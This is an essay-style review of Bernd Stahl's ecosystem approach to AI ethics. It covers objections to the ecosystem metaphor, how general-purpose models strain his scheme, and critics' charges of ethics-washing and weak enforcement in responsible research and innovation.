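To meet the boundary requirement, the company would first recognise that it belongs to an ecosystem and that its work has social consequences. It would then identify its technology, its market and the people it affects. It cannot set the boundary alone, because EU law and its larger suppliers have already set much of it. It also has to decide whether to include rejected applicants, who are not its customers. On Stahl's view it should, because a responsible ecosystem takes account of people outside the market.

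To build knowledge, the company could assess the impact of its software, adopt ethics by design, train its staff, and share what it learns by helping to write industry standards. For governance, it could appoint an AI ethics officer and be open with regulators. Stahl warns that colleagues may then leave ethics to the officer, a worry that also arose in the Human Brain Project.

Suppose the impact assessment shows that the software ranks older applicants lower, and that correcting this makes it worse at predicting whom employers will hire. The three requirements make it more likely that someone notices the problem, knows the options and can raise it with colleagues. But the ecosystem approach doesn't settle whether the company should accept the loss of accuracy, whether the officer can stop a sale, or what to do if a rival keeps selling an uncorrected product, though discrimination law may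 answer some of these questions.

Stahl also doesn't say how much of this work a company with twenty employees can afford. He assumes that the members of an ecosystem want to act responsibly. His example leaves out the hardest case, a company that would lose money by acting responsibly.

### Objections to the ecosystem idea

Phillips and colleagues (2016), in *Innovation ecosystems*, asked what anyone gains by adding "eco-" to the older idea of an innovation system. Their answer, according to Interreg Europe, an EU programme for regional cooperation, was "Very little, and the risks outweigh the benefits." They thought the term overemphasized markets. They also thought the comparison with nature was flawed, because people design innovation ecosystems while natural ones evolve.

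Ritala and Almpanopoulou (*In defense of 'eco' in innovation ecosystem*, 2017) agreed that researchers use "ecosystem" loosely, but replied that organisations and technologies evolve too, even when people have designed parts of them. They suggested keeping the term mainly for market-driven networks and using older terms for public policy. This defence is of limited use to Stahl because policymakers are among his main intended readers.

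Stahl replies that he uses "ecosystem" only as a metaphor, not as a scientific description. This answers the complaint about accuracy but weakens his derivation of the three requirements, which he says he deduced from the characteristics of AI innovation ecosystems. A metaphor cannot support a deduction because it can only suggest ideas, which then need reasons of their own.

The point about design could help Stahl. Ashwin Ramaswami, in Reboot's *What's in an Ecosystem?*, warns that the metaphor can make people resigned to technology as inevitable, when somebody designed and wrote every part of the digital world. If people made an AI ecosystem, we can ask who made it and whom it serves, which the comparison with nature makes easier to forget.

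Stahl also concedes that describing how an ecosystem works cannot show how it ought to work, which philosophers call the is-ought problem. He answers that the "ought" comes from human flourishing, and the ecosystem view supplies facts about how to achieve it. Similarly, ecologists can explain what will keep a wetland alive, but the duty to protect it rests on moral beliefs about nature or future generations. Stahl's answer is sound, but it makes the whole moral argument depend on flourishing, which cannot settle the harder conflicts.

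Using flourishing as the standard also helps counter social Darwinism, the belief that whatever survives competition deserves to survive. By that standard, a company's success does not prove its worth, and society may choose to let a harmful ecosystem die. The risk remains in everyday use of the term "ecosystem" because, as Stahl observes, people usually assume that the main purpose of an innovation ecosystem is to grow.

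Responsibility is a harder problem, because if a data supplier, a software company and an employer together cause harm, each can blame the others. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas thought that explanations of society as a system were largely incompatible with ethics, which starts from individual lives. Stahl replies that systems consist of people, whose moral views affect how the system develops. This is true, but it shows only that ethics can influence an ecosystem, not who has to answer for the harm.

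Stahl's practical solution is to give meta-responsibility to a "central node". For a country, he suggests an office that lends its expertise to existing regulators, an idea based on a proposal by the British non-profit Doteveryone. For a company, he suggests a digital officer, similar to the data protection officers that many European organisations must appoint. The office or officer could make sure that someone is responsible for every duty. But in the research he draws on, the central node of an innovation ecosystem is often a dominant company or its platform. A public office would have to stand up to that company, and Stahl does not explain where it would get the power to do so.

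He also acknowledges that the 2022 paper is purely conceptual and offers no evidence that thinking in terms of ecosystems leads to better results. He suggests that researchers start by collecting data on the ethical views of an ecosystem's members and how these views affect what they do.

### What general-purpose models have overtaken

In the book, which he wrote in 2020, Stahl classed machine learning as narrow AI because a system that had learned to tell cats from dogs needed new training before it could do anything else. He linked general AI to "good old-fashioned AI", the older attempt to build intelligence from symbols and logical rules, which had not succeeded in 65 years. He was agnostic about whether general AI was possible, but thought progress towards it was "exceedingly slow" and did not expect it in the coming decades.

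This part of his scheme is out of date. The leading models of late 2026 write software, prove mathematical theorems, and often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Whether or not we call them general AI, they are not narrow in his sense, and they came from machine learning. Stahl allowed for this when he wrote that machine learning might lead to general AI. But he used his three groups to rank the issues by urgency, with machine learning first and metaphysical issues last, and that ranking no longer works when one model can raise all three kinds of issue at once.

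In Section 4.5 of the book, on metaphysical issues, Stahl discusses superintelligence together with machine consciousness and spends most of the section on whether a machine could be morally responsible. He says these issues are not particularly urgent and calls speculation about what a superintelligent AI might do unenlightening. But whether people can control a very capable AI is a safety question, and it doesn't depend on whether the AI is conscious or a moral agent. His table lists only physical harm under safety, and his examples are self-driving cars and critical healthcare. An AI agent that carries out a long task in a way its users never intended has no obvious place there.

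Stahl's argument about moral agency has held up better. He thinks ethics grows out of the human condition, because people are vulnerable and mortal and can recognise this in one another. In his view, a machine that doesn't share this condition is not a moral agent, however well it calculates. It might pass a "moral Turing test", in which a judge cannot tell it from a person on moral questions, but he thinks this would not settle whether it is a moral agent, so a model's ability to write movingly about grief does not refute his argument.

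One can dispute his premise, since a being very unlike us might understand moral reasons and act on them. But his conclusion has the practical advantage of leaving responsibility with the people who build and use AI.

The issues about living in a digital world also still apply almost unchanged, as do the worries about opaque and unpredictable systems. The boundary requirement is harder to meet, because Stahl advises dividing AI ecosystems by technology and by area of use, such as healthcare or transport, and one model can now serve all of these areas. The small company in his example might well build its ranking software on a model rented from a much larger company. It could assess its own product, but would depend on the supplier to explain how the model works and to warn it before changing anything.

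## How reviewers and critics have received the work

Few people have responded in detail to Stahl's ecosystem approach, and the first who did mostly shared his outlook. Jonathan Hankins reviewed the 2021 book that June for the Fondazione Bassetti, an Italian foundation that promotes responsible innovation. He praised its clear summaries of difficult debates, said readers needed no background in ethics, and recommended it to everyone who follows the foundation. He raised no objections, and much of the review is a quotation from the book's conclusion. The foundation had been writing about Stahl's work since 2013, and Hankins had edited a handbook on responsible innovation with René von Schomberg.

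The book launch drew a similar circle. According to SHERPA's *An ecosystem perspective on the ethics of AI and emerging digital technologies*, the panelists were the neuroscientist Katrin Amunts, the lawyer Stéphanie Laulhé Shaelou and the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, and the philosopher Doris Schroeder moderated. Amunts was scientific research director of the Human Brain Project while Stahl was its ethics director, and Schroeder later wrote a book on AI ethics with him. The person who wrote the book's foreword sat on SHERPA's advisory board, and the series editor was a project colleague. The praise is therefore weak evidence of how the argument fares with people who don't share its starting point, though these ties don't discredit the praise itself.

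SHERPA promised critical questions from the panel, but its write-up contains only Stahl's written answers to the audience. One person asked why flourishing was a better guide than utilitarianism to something like autonomous weapons. Stahl replied that he was sceptical of such weapons and that being killed by one is plainly incompatible with flourishing. He added that someone could legitimately argue that they shorten or deter wars. Flourishing could therefore be used to argue for either side, as it could with the COVID-19 apps.

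### Use and criticism by other scholars

Some scholars have found Stahl's list of ethical issues more useful than his ecosystems. In *The Ethics of AI Value Chains*, Attard-Frost and Widder (2023) organised a review of 67 sources using a typology that he and his colleagues published in 2022. They chose it for its unusual breadth, as it covers six types of benefit, eight types of harm with 30 sub-types, and five metaphysical issues. But they built their own theory around value chains, meaning the regular exchanges of data, money, labour and materials between everyone involved in an AI system. These materials include the water and energy that a data centre uses and the minerals in its hardware. Value chains also show where a system ends more clearly than the ecosystem metaphor does, because a researcher can follow the resources.

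In *Towards transformative innovation ecosystems*, Neudert, Smolka and Böschen (2024) agree with Stahl that most research on innovation ecosystems neglects ethics. But they criticise him for paying little attention to how a responsible ecosystem could survive outside a protected niche such as a publicly funded project. Outside the niche, a new technology has to compete with existing infrastructure, habits and rules, and with companies that profit from the status quo. They make the same criticism of earlier work by two of the three of them.

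Neudert and colleagues give the example of Riversimple, a Welsh company founded in 2001 that has designed a very light hydrogen car. Customers would pay a monthly fee that covers everything, so the company would earn more by making cars that last. Six custodians, who represent the environment, users, staff, neighbours, investors and partners, appoint its managers, which leaves investors in a minority. This is close to what Stahl hopes for. Yet Neudert and colleagues found no reports that the company had started volume production, which they attribute to a lack of refuelling stations and consumer acceptance. Apple, by contrast, ended Nokia's dominance of the smartphone market with the iPhone, and ethics was not an important factor in that competition.

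The criticism is fair, because Stahl's example of a small AI company assumes that the company can afford to be responsible. Neudert and colleagues propose a "transformative innovation ecosystem", which would be responsible and able to change the market around it. They admit that only tentative examples exist.

### NeuroSys as a case study

One of those examples is NeuroSys, a research cluster around Aachen in Germany that develops computer chips modelled on the brain. Part of the Human Brain Project also developed such chips. The cluster's partners include universities, the local government and companies such as Siemens and Ford. Neudert and colleagues, who work inside the cluster as social scientists, observed its events, interviewed members and outside stakeholders, and read its documents. They then held a workshop to turn people's hopes for the cluster into scenarios, refined these with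 experts, and used them at a later event to plan strategy.

The cluster makes three promises: sustainable computing, responsible AI, and more local chip manufacturing. Neudert and colleagues found that members interpreted each promise narrowly or broadly. For some, sustainable computing meant chips that use less energy. Others pointed out that efficient chips can increase total energy use by making computing cheaper, and wanted to change the wider system. Companies tended to resist this broader interpretation because paying for environmental damage could cut their profits. Some scientists feared that focusing only on efficient chips amounted to greenwashing. Some members also treated responsible AI as a matter of data security and left other questions, such as military use, to the ethicists.

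The funding rules may make this worse. NeuroSys can receive public money for up to nine years, but only if the private share of its funding rises from 20% to 35% and then 50%. Neudert and colleagues worry that one company could dominate the cluster and neglect its social aims.

They also report that, after public and academic criticism of the environmental impact of chip factories, NeuroSys researchers added life-cycle analyses and sustainability strategies to their planned work. This is a modest improvement, since studying a chip's environmental impact does not reduce it.

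Neudert and colleagues wrote a case study of the NeuroSys cluster and did not set out to test Stahl's three requirements. They had no comparison cluster, received their funding from NeuroSys, and asked the cluster's coordinators to comment on a draft. Still, the conflict over profit remained even though the cluster had embedded ethicists, regular meetings, outside advisers, and a board that included elected company representatives. This fits Stahl's own warning that his requirements are unlikely to be sufficient.

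### The charge of ethics-washing

More hostile critics suspect that AI ethics is mainly ethics-washing, the use of ethical talk by powerful organisations to look responsible or avoid regulation without changing what they do. These critics target AI ethics and responsible research and innovation (RRI) in general, not Stahl in particular.

Van Maanen (2022), in *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics*, argues that technology companies publish ethical guidelines to deflect concerns about their policies. He thinks this is easy for them because conventional ethics concentrates on principles, dilemmas and theory. He finds its capacity to stop, redirect or even slow big technology companies "rather disappointing", but he wants to make data ethics more political rather than abandon it. Stahl shares his dissatisfaction with lists of principles, although Stahl's alternative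 also begins with an ethical theory.

*Economies of Virtue* (2022) examines whom AI ethics serves, and suggests that people who work with affected communities or inside regulators would probably say AI ethics does "nothing at all". Companies set up ethics boards, hire ethics teams and pay for ethics research, and critics have reason to see these as serving the companies' own ends.

The version of the charge most relevant to Stahl's career concerns publicly funded projects. In *When There's no Fun in Funding*, a guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, Herzog, Hoijtink, van Maanen and two co-authors describe a researcher who joins a four-year project on government use of AI alongside a large technology company. His colleagues have promised to carry out his recommendations, but they dispute, set aside or ignore them. The authors say that researchers who chair ethics boards in large consortia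 sometimes come to feel that the boards exist mainly to satisfy compliance rules.

Herzog and colleagues add that the ethicists involved may not be able to tell that this is happening. This matters for the Human Brain Project because most accounts of what its ethics programme achieved come from people who worked in it. If ethicists can't tell, their sincere belief that the work made a difference is weak evidence that it did. But this also makes the charge hard to disprove, so critics also need to show what an organisation did after receiving the advice.

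Critics of RRI also object to how it handles power. *On with critique!* (2024) draws on three earlier studies. One found that the European Commission treated public participation largely as a way to make Europe more competitive. Another examined a nanotechnology project whose organisers took cooperation for granted and overlooked the politics of deciding whom to invite. The third found that experts sometimes avoid participation by treating a disputed social problem as a technical one. *On with critique!* also cites a report by a Swedish peace research institute that recommended RRI for military AI partly because it might get around political obstacles. This endorsement is awkward for RRI's supporters, who intend it to open decisions to the public.

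### Who could be made to stop

The charge that AI ethics ignores commercial power is unfair to Stahl. His book uses critical theory to examine how economic arrangements hold people back. His article on responsible innovation ecosystems starts from the point that innovation produces losers as well as winners, and he faults the two most-cited papers he examined for covering only how companies can benefit. SHERPA also called for binding law and a new regulator, which is hard to reconcile with the charge that AI ethics helps companies avoid regulation.

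*On with critique!* draws on the same tradition of critical theory as Stahl, particularly the philosopher Andrew Feenberg, but argues that RRI keeps control in the hands of experts. Stahl's practical answer to commercial power is also modest, since it would leave companies free to choose profit over flourishing. In his written answers after the launch, he agreed that AI for social good is marginal next to AI for profit, and said that his three requirements would at least put ecosystems in a position to pursue flourishing.

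His defenders have a better argument about decisions that the law does not cover. No parliament will decide whether a chip project should study its environmental footprint, or whether a neuroscientist should think about how an intelligence agency might use a brain model, so someone inside the project has to raise these questions. The life-cycle analyses at NeuroSys and the dual-use working group in the Human Brain Project both began this way.

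An ethics body that can raise questions can't necessarily stop the work. Google's short-lived 2019 advisory council had unpaid members, planned to meet four times a year, and could only make recommendations. The Human Brain Project's ethics system was far more serious, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that its staff could stop legal research. Local authorities could refuse to approve an animal experiment, and the European Commission could press the project through its reviews.

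Responsible research and innovation (RRI) gets much of its power from its dependence on funders, which critics see as a weakness. The EU's ethics-by-design rule, for example, binds only those who take EU research money. Only a law, a contract or its owners can make any other company stop a project.

Stahl seems to accept this limit. When asked about military AI, he wrote that research can test political claims and expose inconsistencies but "cannot and should not dictate political decisions". That position is reasonable when elected governments make the decisions, but less reassuring when a company does.

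Stahl's critics face the same difficulty. *On with critique!* proposes that the public help design the RRI framework itself. This would change who takes part, but a company could ignore a citizens' panel as easily as it can ignore an ethicist, unless someone had the authority to enforce the panel's decisions.

### RRI after Horizon 2020

RRI might have acquired such authority in Europe. In 2013 the European Commission considered four options for strengthening it, ranging from business as usual to a legally binding initiative, and chose "improved business as usual". The Horizon 2020 research programme (2014–2020) set aside €462 million for work on science and society and had funded about 150 RRI projects by 2020.

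By then the Commission had shifted its attention away from RRI. Von Schomberg had left the department responsible for RRI in 2012, and from 2015 a new research commissioner, Carlos Moedas, promoted open science instead. Horizon Europe, the programme for 2021 to 2027, gives RRI no special place. It still supports ethics, gender equality, open science and citizen science, but as separate aims.

Many parts of RRI survived, which one can read as success, but they are mostly the parts an official can check. The more ambitious idea, that society should help decide what innovation is for, had little protection once the Commission's priorities changed. That change came just as Stahl was publishing a book that relied on policymakers already knowing RRI.

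The approach is still used in Britain. *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023) presents a "CARE and Act" framework that belongs to the RRI tradition. The framework is part of eight Alan Turing Institute workbooks that civil servants use to train colleagues in running AI projects. One of the institute's funders was the research council that had adapted the AREA framework.

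### Stahl's later work and its uptake

As RRI lost support in EU policy, Stahl emphasised ecosystems more. Stahl (2022), in *From computer ethics and the ethics of AI*, proposed an "ethics of digital ecosystems" as the successor to both fields, so that ethicists would not need a new specialism for every technology. Stahl (2023) then applied meta-responsibility to AI. He asked which responsibilities people and organisations must hold for the whole ecosystem to count as responsible, rather than who is responsible for one harmful decision. Stahl (2024), in *From Corporate Digital Responsibility to Responsible Digital Ecosystems*, extended the argument from single companies to the networks they belong to.

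Stahl returned to listing issues in a 2024 article on ChatGPT. He and Damian Eke, a colleague from the Human Brain Project, applied existing checklists for emerging technologies and found concerns ranging from bias and accountability to environmental harm. The article broadened a debate that had focused on matters such as authorship, but it did not test the ecosystem approach.

In *Towards trustworthy medical AI ecosystems*, Christian Herzog, Sabrina Blank and Stahl (2025) distinguish two reasons a hospital may trust a supplier. The supplier's product may work reliably, or the hospital may believe the supplier has the right motives. The distinction is useful because a supplier can be reliable for years and then change its product in ways that suit only itself. Herzog, Blank and Stahl propose how to support responsible innovation but do not test whether that support works.

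Others now use language similar to Stahl's. For example, BRAID, a £15.9 million British programme that brings the arts and humanities into work on AI, published a study by Tollon and Vallor (2025) in *The Responsible AI Ecosystem*. The similarity is poor evidence of his influence, because "ecosystem" was already common in AI policy when he took it up.

Torkestani and Mansouri's (2025) *SCOR*, a framework for governing AI across networks of organisations, is similar to Stahl's approach but draws little on his work. It has four parts: a shared ethical charter, design sessions with stakeholders, continuous oversight, and adaptation to changing regulation. Torkestani and Mansouri cite James Moore's original work on business ecosystems and a 2017 article on RRI that Stahl co-wrote, but not Stahl's 2021 book or his later work on ecosystems.

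SCOR goes further than Stahl on cost and enforcement. Small companies could share an ethics board, and committees could impose sanctions on members that break the charter. Joining would still be voluntary, so the companies most in need of sanctions could stay out. Torkestani and Mansouri also propose measuring the share of stakeholder recommendations an organisation adopts, but they warn that a 90% rate could hide the rejection of the most important ones. They have no pilot data, but they suggest a trial of six to twelve months, in a field such as recruitment or medical diagnosis, that would compare results before and after.
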